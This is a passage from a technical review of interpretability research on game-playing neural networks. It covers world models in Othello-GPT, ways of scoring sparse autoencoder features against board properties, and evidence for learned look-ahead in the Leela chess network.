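When a model has learned only one game, its representation of the rules is hard to distinguish from its representation of the board, because the rules and the moves together determine the board. *MetaOthello* addresses this by training models on two games at once. In a variant called NoMidFlip, a move flips only the two outermost discs of a flanked row, so the middle disc in a row of three keeps its colour. The same sequence of moves can be legal in both games but lead to different boards.

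If a list of moves fits both games, the best prediction for the next move x is a mixture,

P(x) = P(A) · [x is legal in A] / N_A + P(B) · [x is legal in B] / N_B,

where P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities of the two games given the moves so far, N_A and N_B are the numbers of legal moves, and each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. The model's predictions were close to this ideal.

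The researchers traced the model's choice between the games to a small circuit in the fourth and fifth of its eight layers. Neurons in the fourth layer mark the squares where the two boards differ, and an attention head in the fifth passes this information on. To test the circuit, the researchers measured how the model divided probability between moves legal only in standard Othello and moves legal only in the other game. The standard Othello moves received 48 percent of this probability. Editing the circuit in one direction raised their share to 68 percent, and editing it in the other lowered it to 1 percent. A similar edit to the next most important head in the fifth layer had no effect.

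The detector of illegal moves lacks this kind of causal evidence. This evidence shows that the circuit affects which game's rules the model follows, but not that the model has a general, editable flipping rule. A related edit in the fifth layer changed the predicted moves but hardly changed how well a probe could read the NoMidFlip board, so the circuit seems to select between results the model has already computed.

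The model handled DelFlank, a more distant variant, differently. In DelFlank, a move removes flanked discs instead of flipping them, and a player may play on any square next to a disc of their own. On sequences legal in both DelFlank and standard Othello, a probe read the standard board with about 99 percent accuracy but the DelFlank board with only 67 percent. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, only about 19 would still be legal in Othello at move ten, so treating such sequences as Othello has almost no effect on the model's overall performance. On ordinary DelFlank games, the same probe was accurate. A model may therefore represent a game's board well on typical inputs and poorly on unusual ones under the same rules.

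### Whether local rules amount to a world model

*MetaOthello* defines a world model as an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the state behind the data. The Othello-GPT trained on random games meets this definition. Yuan and Søgaard describe a world model as a mapping of a world, ideally a homomorphism, meaning that changes in the representation correspond to changes on the board. The compression and distinction tests use the model's output to check something close to this, and the same model nearly passes them. Neither definition restricts how the model computes the board, so a large collection of local rules could satisfy both.

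The local rules are evidence against the stronger claim that Othello-GPT has learned one general rule for flipping discs and applies it to every square and direction, as a programmer would. Neuron 421, for example, covers only one row and ignores the discs' colours.

Readers of *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* raised two good objections in the comments. One is that any fast parallel computation looks like a bag of heuristics when you examine its internals. An ordinary program for finding legal moves also runs a long series of local checks in a loop, and if a machine ran them all at once, the loop would no longer be visible. The other is that a transformer can't simply replay the game. Once a layer has completed the board after the previous move, only later layers can use it to compute the current board. A full replay can take up to 60 steps, and Othello-GPT has eight layers.

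The first commenter suggests counting a collection of rules as an algorithm if a short description can generate all of them. This criterion depends on how regular the rules are, not how many there are. Othello-GPT seems to have a world model of the board, but there is little evidence so far that it represents the rules in such a general form.

Othello's symmetry can help test whether one short description generates a model's rules or the model learned each rule separately. Reflecting a position across one of the board's long diagonals reflects its legal moves in the same way, and random games contain both versions equally often. If one short description generates the rules, the model's neurons should detect a pattern and its mirror image about equally well, and its rare illegal moves should be spread evenly between the two. If the model learned each rule separately, it should do consistently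 worse on some patterns than on their mirror images.

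## Scoring sparse features against known properties of the board

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) might reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for, but without labels it is harder to tell whether its features are the right ones.

Researchers often judge an SAE by two numbers. One, L0, is the average number of features active on an input. The other, loss recovered, measures how well the network still predicts when the SAE's output replaces its activations:

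(H* − H₀) / (H − H₀).

Here H is the network's normal prediction error, H* is its error when the SAE's output replaces the activations, and H₀ is its error when the activations are set to zero. A score of 1 means that the replacement does not increase the error.

An SAE can do well on both numbers with features that differ from the network's own. Suppose a network adds one direction to its activations when White has a knight on f3 and another when White has a pawn on e4. An SAE with one feature for each direction needs both features to describe a position with both pieces. If it also has a feature equal to their sum, it needs only that one. The description is equally accurate but sparser, so training favours the combined feature even though the network represents the pieces separately.

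Better reconstruction doesn't guarantee more interpretable features. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a feature is active and how strongly. They reconstruct activations better than standard SAEs, but in a blinded comparison people found the two kinds of features about equally interpretable.

### Coverage and board reconstruction

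Karvonen and colleagues used board games to add an outside check. For chess, they listed 768 properties of the form "this type of piece stands on this square", along with strategic properties such as forks and pins. For Othello, they listed 128, one for each disc colour on each square.

They count a feature as "on" when its activity exceeds a fraction t of its maximum, and then treat it as a detector for a property. Suppose 200 of 1,000 positions have a white knight on f3, and feature A is on in 100 positions, 98 of which have the knight. Precision is the share of these 100 positions that have the knight, 0.98. Recall is the share of the 200 knights for which the feature is on, 0.49. The F1 score combines them,

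F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

and is high only if both are high. The table adds two more invented features, B and C, where A and B are never on together.

| Detector | On in | Knight on f3 | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 98 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| B | 100 | 97 | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| C | 250 | 180 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| A or B | 200 | 195 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

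Coverage takes the best single feature for each property and averages the scores:

Cov = (1/|G|) Σ_g max F1(feature i at threshold t; g),

where G is the list of properties and the maximum is over all features i and ten thresholds t from 0 to 0.9. In the example, feature C gives the knight a score of 0.80.

Board reconstruction asks whether the features can jointly recover the board. Using 1,000 games, Karvonen and colleagues first find every feature that has a precision of at least 0.95 for some property. On 1,000 other games, they predict that a property holds if any of its precise features is on, and compute

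Rec = (1/N) Σₙ F1(predicted board n; real board n),

again with the best threshold. This F1 covers all the pieces on a board together. For the knight on f3, the method ignores C and uses A and B, which miss only five of the 200 knights. A dictionary that divides a property among several precise features can therefore have low coverage and high reconstruction.

The chess scores leave out pieces on their starting squares, because their presence can be guessed from how far the game has gone. Probes find very little information about the board in the first layer of Chess-GPT, yet an SAE on that layer had a reconstruction score of 0.52 with these pieces included, compared with 0.01 without them.

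### What the scores show

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs for each game, on the activations after the sixth of eight layers in Chess-GPT and Othello-GPT. The table gives the best scores for the position of the pieces.

| | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
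| SAE, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

(A breakdown by property in the same paper gives lower scores for the chess board, 0.41 and 0.67, so the exact figures are uncertain.)

The comparison with untrained networks shows that the high scores depend on what the trained networks learned. The gap between SAEs and probes is harder to interpret. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that SAEs do not capture all the information in the activations, but the gap may also arise because probes are trained on the labels and SAEs are not. The reconstruction score also depends on the rule used to read the board from the features, and the researchers note that other rules might give quite different results.

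Coverage of the strategic properties varies widely, as does the score on an untrained network.

| Property | Linear probe | SAE coverage | SAE coverage, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player to move is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| *En passant* is legal | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Player to move has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Player to move can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
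| Pin | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The 0.96 for having a queen is much less impressive than the 0.90 for *en passant*, because an untrained network scores almost the same on the queen property. Players usually have a queen early in the game and often lose it later, so a feature that tracks the move number would score well. A feature that is always on can also get a respectable F1 score if the property is common. If a check were available in 35 percent of positions, such a feature would score 0.52. Even the probe scores poorly on forks and pins, so the network may not represent them linearly, in which case missing them would be little evidence against an SAE.

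Karvonen and colleagues also used the scores to evaluate a new training method, p-annealing. A standard SAE is penalised in proportion to the total activity of its features, Σ fᵢ. This makes it understate how active they are, an effect known as shrinkage. Penalising the number of active features would avoid this, but the number changes in jumps, so gradient descent cannot minimise it. p-annealing instead uses the penalty

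λ Σ fᵢᵖ

and lowers p from 1 to 0.2 during training. With p = 1, one feature with activity 4 costs as much as two features with activity 2. With p = 0.5, the single feature costs 2 and the pair 2.83, so the penalty favours using fewer features. Training begins with p = 1 because a low p from the start tends to leave the SAE stuck in a poor solution.

p-annealing improved standard SAEs on both the old and the new measures. Their coverage became comparable to that of Gated SAEs, which need 50 percent more computation per pass.

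SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 features did equally well on L0 and loss recovered, but the larger ones scored higher on the new measures, coverage and reconstruction. Karvonen and colleagues regard this as a real improvement that the old measures miss. This is plausible, but coverage is based on the best feature for each property, so some of the gain may come from having twice as many candidates. Comparing both sizes on an untrained network would show how much.

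Researchers still use such scores to choose between dictionaries. For their work on illegal moves, Cao and colleagues ranked candidate dictionaries by the average of coverage, reconstruction, loss recovered and a measure of reconstruction accuracy. *Playing Dumb* (2026), a study of Maia-2, selected its SAEs by how well single features detected 93 labelled chess concepts. It sensibly kept these separate from the concepts in its main experiments, since an SAE chosen for its score on a set of concepts will tend to score well on that set.

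### Nine features out of 180

In early 2024, before these measures existed, a researcher reported that an SAE had found only 9 of 180 board features in a version of Othello-GPT. Linear probes detected these 180 combinations of a square and its state with an AUC above 0.9, but not the other 12, which were for the four central squares. The researcher counted a board feature as found if one of the SAE's 1,024 features also had an AUC above 0.9 for it.

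All nine features distinguished empty squares from occupied ones. This is easy in Othello, because a square outside the centre is occupied exactly when it appears in the list of moves. None of the nine required the model to track flips.

The result depended partly on the setup. Changing the SAE and trying earlier layers, as readers suggested, raised the count from 9 to 33. The model was also weak, with an error rate of about 5 percent on legal moves, compared with 0.01 percent for the original Othello-GPT. However, another group reported very similar results with the original model.

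Other researchers questioned the criterion. A probe can read the colour of each square, but the model may not store the board one square at a time. Even if it does, the sparsity penalty may favour features for combinations of squares. One SAE feature was active when the five squares from f2 to f6 were all white. This feature gives information about each of the five squares, but it is a poor detector for any one of them because it is off whenever another is not white. One critic predicted that combinations of features would classify the board well.

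Karvonen and colleagues' Othello scores fit this prediction, with a coverage of only 0.52 but a reconstruction of 0.95. This is not a clean test, because they used larger SAEs than the 2024 report did and did not score empty squares. Still, the original criterion probably made the SAE look much worse at capturing the whole board than it was.

The 2024 report was still right that when a network represents a concept people understand, an SAE may find other features people understand but miss that concept. A probe trained on labels is therefore safer for someone looking for one particular concept.

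The dispute also shows that it is risky to treat a list of human concepts as the true features. Li and colleagues had already run into this problem with black and white discs. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) argues that SAEs describe Othello-GPT better than probes do, because probes mainly detect whatever helps with classification. A low coverage score may therefore be due to a flaw in the SAE or in the list.

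### Starting from the features

In *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhang (2026) asked how many sparse features a list of board properties can explain. He trained a six-layer model on random games of 6×6 Othello and described each position with about 700 yes-or-no properties. He then fitted a decision tree to each sparse feature, much as earlier work had done for Othello-GPT's neurons.

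Zhang used both SAEs and transcoders. A transcoder also has a dictionary of sparse features, but it learns to imitate the computation of a layer's neurons instead of reconstructing the activations. Trees predicted 58.1 percent of transcoder features with an F1 above 0.99 in the first layer, but 1.8 percent in the last. For SAEs, the share fell from 35.8 to 6.8 percent. Many early features had very simple rules, such as "nobody has played on this square yet".

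To find out why some features were hard to explain, Zhang also tried random forests of 100 trees. For 13 percent of transcoder features and 20 percent of SAE features, neither method reached an F1 of 0.9. He concludes that his list lacks the right properties for these features. That is probably true of some, but others may be mixtures that no reasonable property would describe.

Zhang argues that poor training can't explain the remaining features, because replacing a layer's activations or computation with the sparse version barely changed the model's accuracy. This doesn't quite follow, because a dictionary can preserve the network's output and still combine or divide its features, as the knight and pawn example shows.

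He also edited features and checked the moves against the rules. In one game, he switched off the feature for the move just played and switched on the feature for a different move. The probability of moves legal only after the real move fell from 12.7 to 0.2 percent, and the probability of a move legal only after the substitute rose from 0.05 to 14.1 percent. This is strong evidence that the model uses these two features. But all the edits he describes in detail come from the same game, so it is unclear how often such edits would work.

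### Checking features in Leela with written rules

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) extracted sparse features from the 15-layer version of Leela. It used transcoders for the neurons and a similar method, Lorsa, for the attention heads, each with 16,384 features per layer. Each feature is active on particular squares, so a label can specify where the feature should be active as well as when.

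Each of 21 features was scored by how well its activity matched a rule written for it in terms of the board or the network's output. A feature counted as active on a square if its activity there exceeded 10 percent of its maximum.

| Label | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
| Piece that the player's pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| Square that the player's bishop can reach (layer 8) | 98.7% | 85.8% |
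| Queen that can be exchanged | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| Square where the opponent's queen threatens mate in one | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| Square of the same colour as the player's king | 100% | 8.6% |

Leela receives the board as input, and the feature for the opponent's knight is in the network's first layer, so that feature's perfect score mainly confirms that the method works. The feature for a mating threat is more interesting because detecting the threat takes some computation. Such threats are rare, so the feature's 67 percent precision is far better than chance.

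These 21 features were selected from almost half a million, so they are weak evidence of how many features have a clear meaning. In a broader but more subjective assessment, three chess players rated features from 1 to 5 for how consistent their activity was, without knowing which method had produced them. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, Lorsa features 3.73 and ordinary neurons 2.05. A player could see a consistent pattern and rate a feature highly even if nobody had named the pattern correctly.

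Monroe and colleagues sampled features more fairly in their work on Chessformer. They trained a transcoder with 8,192 features on two layers of an early version of Maia-3 and labelled the first 20 features from each layer, where the order of the features is arbitrary. The labels include a knight or bishop pinned to a rook and a king in danger of back-rank mate, but they marked several features "not interpretable". They based the labels on the positions and squares where each feature was most active, reported no precision or recall, and call the results preliminary. Applying Lin and colleagues' rules to a sample like this would give a much better measure of how often the labels are right.

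### Precise features with low recall

Low recall often results from feature splitting, in which a dictionary divides one concept among several narrower features. Kutasov and Steinberg found examples in *Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check in ChessGPT*, among 30 features that had scored as perfect detectors of check. One was mostly active for checks by a knight, and another for checks by a rook or queen from the side. If each were labelled simply "check", it would have high precision and low recall. Absorption also lowers recall, because a general feature stays off in cases that a more specific feature already covers.

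Lin and colleagues think that splitting or absorption explains much of the low recall in Leela. This is plausible for the colour of the king's square. They show a position in which the feature is active on every square of that colour, so it may respond to the colour only in certain kinds of position, and their rule does not describe those kinds.

A wrong label can also have fairly high precision and low recall. Suppose a feature detects a queen and a bishop that both attack the same square next to a castled king. This often threatens mate, so the label "mating threat" would have fairly high precision, but its recall would be low because many mating threats involve other arrangements of pieces.

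Feature splitting alone can't explain why the mating-threat feature has a precision of only 67 percent, because a feature for one kind of mating threat would still be active only when there is such a threat. Lin and colleagues suggest that weak, irrelevant activity lowers the precision of some features. If that is the cause here, precision should rise when only strong activity is counted. If it doesn't rise, the label is probably wrong.

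If the dictionary has split a concept across several features, other features should be active in the cases the first one misses, and a narrower rule should raise the first feature's recall without lowering its precision. To rule out a wrong label, a researcher can construct positions where only one of the rival labels applies, for example by adding a defender so that the queen and bishop still attack the square but no longer threaten mate.

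Even features with perfect scores need this last test. In chess notation, a move that gives check ends with a plus sign, so Chess-GPT can detect check without working out the position. When Kutasov and Steinberg deleted the sign from the text, the 30 features were almost never active, even though the king was still in check. "The last move ended with a plus sign" therefore seems a better label for them than "check".

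The model can also infer check without the plus sign that marks it. When the text stopped just before a plus sign, the model predicted the sign about 97 percent of the time. Without the sign, it still gave about 60 percent probability to legal moves, compared with almost 100 percent normally. The 30 features therefore miss some of what the model represents about check. The model does use them, though, since raising their activity made it more likely to predict the letter K, which begins a king move.

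The comparison with an untrained network did not reveal this problem. The untrained network's coverage for check was only 0.13, even though the plus sign was in the text. This baseline shows that the trained network learned something, but not whether it learned the chess concept or a clue in the notation.

### A mate in one that Leela nearly misses

Labelled features can also help explain a single decision. Lin and colleagues chose a position in which White can checkmate immediately by capturing on h7 with the queen. Leela's policy gives this move a probability of only 28.8 percent, compared with 35.8 percent for a pawn capture on g7 and 26.1 percent for a queen capture on d7.

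To find out which features affect each move, researchers removed every active feature in turn and recorded how much the move's probability changed. They kept the 200 most influential features and measured how removing one changed the later ones. They call the resulting network of features a reasoning pathway.

The mate works because a bishop on d3 protects the queen on h7, while Black's rook on f7 can't defend that square. Lin and colleagues found features for both facts. Three features pass information about the bishop from d3 to h7, and blocking this transfer lowered the probability of the mate from 28.8 to 23.4 percent. Another feature marks squares that the opposing rook covers. When they copied its activity from g7 to h7, as if the rook defended h7, the mate's probability fell to 9.3 percent, as expected if the feature's label is correct.

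A stronger edit, which subtracted twice each bishop feature's contribution, reduced the probability to 0.7 percent. This result is less convincing because the edit does more than remove the features and may produce activations that never arise in a real position.

The most surprising result involves White's pawn on g2, which plays no part in the mate. When Lin and colleagues took the pawn off the board, the probability of the mate rose to 91.7 percent. When they left the pawn there but removed the "own pawn" feature on g2, the probability rose to 90.6 percent. The similar effects, together with the label's 100 percent precision and recall in the earlier check, are good evidence that the feature is how Leela represents this pawn.

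Lin and colleagues also propose that the pawn makes Leela overestimate how secure its defence is and so play too cautiously to find the mate. The evidence for this explanation is much weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. They traced the effect through a feature for queen exchanges, but suppressing that feature raised the probability of the mate by only 3.6 percentage points, compared with about 62 for removing the pawn feature. A related edit, meant to make g7 seem vulnerable, lowered the probability of the pawn capture there by just 3.2 points. Most of the pawn's effect must therefore come from other features or from several acting together.

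## Testing whether a chess network looks ahead and plays what it finds

Leela's network plays well for a program that doesn't try out moves. A Lichess bot that uses only the network's policy reached a rating above 2600 in fast games. The network may recognise moves that tend to be good in similar positions, or it may look ahead, meaning that it represents future moves internally and uses them to choose its current move. McGrath and colleagues' probe for mate threats gave only weak evidence of look-ahead, because a mate threat already exists on the current board.

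Jenner, Kapur and colleagues tested this with chess puzzles in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). A puzzle has one winning line, so the researcher knows in advance which future moves a network would need to consider. In one example, White gives up a knight on g6, Black must take it with a pawn, and White mates by moving a rook to h4. Jenner and colleagues count each side's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third.

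Leela scores a move from the final activations on the squares where the piece starts and lands. The researchers guessed that earlier layers also store a future move on the squares where it starts and lands. If so, the activations on h4 should strongly affect whether Leela plays the knight move, even though no piece can profitably go to h4 yet. If Leela picks the knight move only from general features of the position, h4 should matter little more than other squares.

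### Selecting puzzles with a weaker network

Many puzzles have an obvious first move, and a network could solve these without looking ahead. To remove such puzzles from a set of 900,000 from Lichess, Jenner and colleagues used a much smaller chess network, with 390,000 parameters compared with Leela's 109 million. They discarded a puzzle if the small network gave more than 10 percent probability to any of the winning side's moves.

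They also required Leela to give each of these moves a probability of at least 50 percent, because if Leela gets a puzzle wrong, it may still have looked ahead along some other line, but nobody would know which squares to examine. Finally, the small network had to give the opponent's reply a probability of at least 50 percent, so that the line was predictable. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

This selection favours sacrifices. In 83 percent of the remaining puzzles, up from 47 percent before the selection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures the piece that just moved there.

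### Replacing the activations on one square

In activation patching, researchers run a network on one input but replace some of its activations with those from another input. If the output changes a lot, the replaced activations carried information that the network needed. Because the replacements come from a real run, they are less likely to be meaningless, although the mixture of two runs is still artificial.

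To create the second input, Jenner and colleagues made one small change to each puzzle by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. With an unrelated position, almost every activation would differ and the test would provide no evidence about look-ahead. They kept changes that reduced Leela's probability for the winning move to below 10 percent but hardly affected the small network. Such a change spoils the winning line for a reason that a weak player would overlook.

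They then ran Leela on the original puzzle and replaced the activations of one square after one layer. They measured the effect as the fall in the log odds of the winning move,

log(p / (1 − p)) − log(p′ / (1 − p′)),

where p is the move's probability before the replacement and p′ its probability afterwards.

Replacing the activations on the third move's landing square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. For comparison, the researchers took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than this one, the first move's landing square and the square with the changed piece. Those largest effects averaged 0.55. This is a demanding comparison, because the largest of 61 effects will be fairly high by chance alone.

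The order in which squares become important also fits look-ahead. In early layers, the changed square has the largest effect. The third move's landing square becomes important in the middle layers, and the first move's landing square dominates in late layers. This is the order to expect if Leela computes how the change affects the rook move and then uses the result to evaluate the knight move.

### Cutting a single connection

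If information about the third move influences the first, some part of the network must carry it from one move's square to the other's. Attention heads can do this because each has a weight for every pair of squares, 4,096 in all, that determines how much information passes between them. Jenner and colleagues patched each of the network's 360 attention heads in turn, and L12H12, a head in layer 12, had by far the largest average effect.

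The researchers set one of these weights to zero, the one that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. In more than 10 percent of puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the winning move by over 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 18 percent. Setting all 4,095 of the head's other weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. This is a strikingly large effect for one of the network's roughly 1.5 million attention weights. But the effect was smaller in the large majority of puzzles, so L12H12 is probably only one of several routes for this information.

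Other heads seem to work out what the third move would achieve. By inspecting examples, the researchers found 22 heads whose attention follows the moves of a knight, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. When the third move was by a rook, for example, they blocked the information leaving its landing square through the rook heads. They left the connection to the rook's starting square intact so that the network could still represent the move itself. In puzzles that continue after the third move, this kind of edit lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of cases. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

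### Reading the third move from the activations

Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to predict where the third move lands. It gives each square y the score

h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_t + c,

where h_y is the list of activations on y, h_t is the list on the first move's landing square, and U, V and c are learned. The scores are then converted to probabilities. L12H12 computes part of its attention weights with a formula of the same form, which is why the researchers chose it.

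After layer 12, the probe was right 92 percent of the time. On a network with random weights, it was right 15 percent of the time, so the probe's own training cannot account for most of its accuracy on Leela. The 92 percent applies only to puzzles with a forced line that Leela solves, so it is weak evidence of how often Leela represents a future move in an ordinary game. A stricter baseline would be the same probe on the small network, which plays chess but fails these puzzles. This would show how well a network represents the third move without having found the solution.

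All the results are weaker in the 17 percent of puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares. In those puzzles, cutting the single connection in L12H12 has less effect than cutting all the others. The evidence for look-ahead is therefore strongest for sacrifices, and Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

### Longer lines and alternative lines

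In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves. The results depend heavily on which moves share a landing square, so Cruz sorted puzzles by this pattern. In the pattern 112, the first two moves land on one square and the third on another. In 123, all three land on different squares, and in 122, the second and third land on the same square.

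| Last three moves | Effect of patching the third move's square | Effect of patching the fifth move's square |
|---|---|---|
| Final move lands on a new square after a capture on the previous one (112, 11223) | strongest | strongest |
| All three land on different squares (123, 11234) | intermediate | intermediate |
| Final move captures the piece that just moved (122, 11233) | weakest | weakest |

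The matching order suggests that Leela uses a similar mechanism for both moves. Head L12H12 supports this because in some patterns it carries information from the fifth move's square to the first move's. In exceptions such as the pattern 12334, the head mostly carries information from the third move, although Cruz expected the fifth. The head is also more important in puzzles that end in mate, while another head, L12H17, is more important in those that do not.

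Cruz concludes that Leela looks ahead as far as the seventh move, which is the player's own fourth. The evidence is thin. A probe for the seventh move was only slightly more accurate on Leela than on a network with random weights, and patching that move's square had a small effect.

Probes can read the opponent's moves (the second and fourth) from Leela's activations, but it is unclear whether Leela uses them. When these moves have their own landing squares, patching those squares has little direct effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in these puzzles may be obvious. They also point out that hiding the opponent's best reply would not make the first move look worse, so patching might miss information that Leela does use.

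To test whether Leela considers more than one line, Cruz looked for puzzles in which it assigns a probability of at least 30 percent to each of two first moves and has a clear continuation for both. Only about 600 of 4 million puzzles met all the conditions. Replacing the activations on the third square of one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move.

This is good evidence that Leela represents continuations for both moves, but not that it compares them. The probabilities of all moves must add up to 1, so lowering one move's probability raises the others, even if the network assesses every line separately. The samples were also small, with 36 to 111 puzzles per pattern in the patching results.

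### A shortcut for reading ladders in Go

A network can sometimes predict the outcome of a long sequence without representing its moves. In Go, for example, a ladder is a chase in which every attacking move forces a reply, and the stones form a staircase across the board. At the edge, the attacker captures the whole group. But if one of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, is already in the path, the group escapes.

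Du (2023), in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, studied how Leela Zero's network handles this without search. In 50 pairs of positions that differed in whether there was a breaker, the network's typical probability for continuing the ladder was 39.7 percent without one and 3.4 percent with one. Du then replaced activations in the position without a breaker by those from the position with one. The effect of each replacement is

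(log p′ − log p_without) / (log p_with − log p_without),

where p′ is the probability after the replacement. A result of 100 percent means that the replaced activations account for the whole difference.

The network has 40 layers with 256 channels each, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board. Replacing only channel 118 in the first five layers had an effect of 79.9 percent, compared with 15.7 percent for the channel with the next largest effect.

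Channel 118 probably detects a defending stone along the diagonal rather than a failing ladder, and it does not seem to follow the ladder move by move. In these layers, information can travel only two points per layer in each direction, and the channel distinguishes the two positions almost as soon as information about the breaker can arrive. It also reacts in nearly the same way if one of the attacker's stones is moved so that there is no ladder.

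The network has separate mechanisms for the four directions in which a ladder can run, although the rules of Go treat them alike. It is also less accurate on unusually short or long ladders. A general procedure for following forced moves should not have either limitation. A Go expert who commented on the work had a similar impression that such networks count liberties, the empty points next to a group, using layers of learned heuristics that almost always work.

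Du's result shows why good judgement of a sequence is weak evidence of look-ahead, but it does not settle whether Leela's chess network, a transformer trained on another game, looks ahead. The puzzle experiments are more convincing because they examine the squares of particular future moves.

### Look-ahead or patterns that span several moves

*Evidence against learned search in a chess-playing neural network* proposes that Leela has memorised patterns that span several moves, such as "a knight can be sacrificed here if a rook can then reach the h-file". To apply this pattern, the network would have to check whether the rook can get to h4, so h4 would be important and a probe could read the rook move. Memorised patterns could therefore produce the results that Jenner and colleagues found by patching, cutting connections and probing.

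A procedure for following moves could generalise to unfamiliar positions, whereas patterns work only in positions similar to those seen in training. The post tested this generalisation with composed chess problems, which often look unlike positions from real games. Removing problems with unusual rules, faulty solutions or more than one winning move left 1,895 of the original 193,704.

Leela chose the right first move in slightly over half of the mates. It solved longer mates somewhat more often than shorter ones, whereas a human or an engine that searches would find longer mates harder. Whether it chose the right move also hardly affected its value output. It predicted about a 40 percent chance of winning in the mates it solved and 30 percent in those it missed. If Leela had found the mate, the first number should have been close to 100 percent.

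In a reply, Jenner suggests that these problems are so hard that Leela often gets the first move right partly by luck. The small network is meant to exclude such cases from the original experiments, since a weaker network would probably also choose a move that merely looks natural. This is a reasonable answer, but it limits what we can learn from the composed problems about puzzles that Leela can solve without luck. It would be more informative to check whether the value output on the original 22,500 puzzles is higher where cutting the connection in L12H12 has a larger effect.

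The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Jenner expects that most of Leela's parameters store knowledge and patterns, and thinks look-ahead plausibly accounts for only a small part of its strength. The post accepts that look-ahead may occasionally contribute. They still disagree about whether Leela has anything like a reusable procedure. L12H12 seems to serve both the third and the fifth move, which is some evidence for such a procedure, though Cruz acknowledges that the results cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

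One proposed test is to train Leela further on helpmates, problems in which both sides cooperate to reach checkmate. A general procedure for following moves should still be useful there, but patterns learned from competitive games should be less useful. Jenner expects Leela to learn helpmates faster than a new network whichever of the two it relies on, so the result would be hard to interpret.

A more complete description of the computation would help more. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) criticises the chess studies for isolating particular mechanisms without explaining the whole algorithm. It studies a network that plays Sokoban, a game of pushing boxes onto target squares. On an enlarged level, the network's internal plan fades and cannot extend beyond 10 to 15 squares, and the network fails. With an equally detailed account of Leela, researchers should be able to predict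 which puzzles are too long for it.

### Forgotten puzzles

Even if a network looks ahead correctly, it may not play the move it finds. Sandmann and colleagues looked for such cases by reading a policy from every layer of Leela. Their method extends the logit lens. For each layer, it sets the contributions of all later layers to zero and passes the remaining activations to the network's usual policy output.

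The network never produces moves this way itself, so the researchers first checked that the intermediate policies made sense by having them play one another. The policy read from the input had a rating of 351, those from the middle layers about 1,000, the one from the second-to-last layer 1,670, and the full network 2,268.

Leela's final output was right on 88.6 percent of 10,000 general puzzles. Many of the remaining puzzles were "forgotten", meaning an earlier layer had solved them. The researchers collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles, using nearly the same selection criteria as Jenner and colleagues. Almost half of these puzzles end in checkmate, and in 87.3 percent the solution involves a sacrifice. In 68.3 percent, the final output is a quiet move instead.

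An early layer could solve some of these puzzles by accident. There are many intermediate policies, and some early ones favour captures and checks, which are often the right moves in puzzles. Such accidents cannot explain most of the cases, because 63.4 percent of forgotten puzzles are still solved just before the feed-forward step in the network's final layer and are lost only in that step.

Sandmann and colleagues also repeated the look-ahead tests:

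- Patching the third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers.
- Cutting the single connection in L12H12 lowered the log odds of the solution by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of puzzles. In 61.6 percent, it had a larger effect than cutting the head's other 4,095 connections.
- The probe for the third move was up to 79 percent accurate, compared with 90 percent on solved puzzles. Probes on a network with random weights were also less accurate on forgotten puzzles.

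The researchers then took forgotten puzzles where patching showed look-ahead and the second-last layer still ranked the solution first. Cutting the one connection removed the solution from first place in 29.9 percent of them. Look-ahead therefore helps produce the intermediate answer in a good share of these puzzles, though not necessarily in all. It still raises the solution's probability in the final output, but not by enough to make it the top move.

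### Steering against caution

Since the final output so often replaces a sacrifice with a quiet move, Sandmann and colleagues suspected that late layers favour safety. They measured this with Stockfish 8's formulas for concepts such as king safety. For a layer ℓ and a concept c, the preference is

Σₘ π_ℓ(m) [c(sₘ) − c(s)],

where π_ℓ(m) is the probability that the layer's policy gives to move m, s is the current position and sₘ is the position after the move. A positive value means that the layer tends to choose moves that increase the concept. Early and middle layers favour threats against the opponent, while later layers increasingly favour moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

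To test whether this preference causes the mistakes, the researchers calculated the direction in a layer's activations that would most increase the preference in the final output. They averaged this direction over ordinary positions, not puzzles, and added it to or subtracted it from the activations while Leela solved puzzles. They chose the strength of the edit on half the puzzles and measured the result on the other half.

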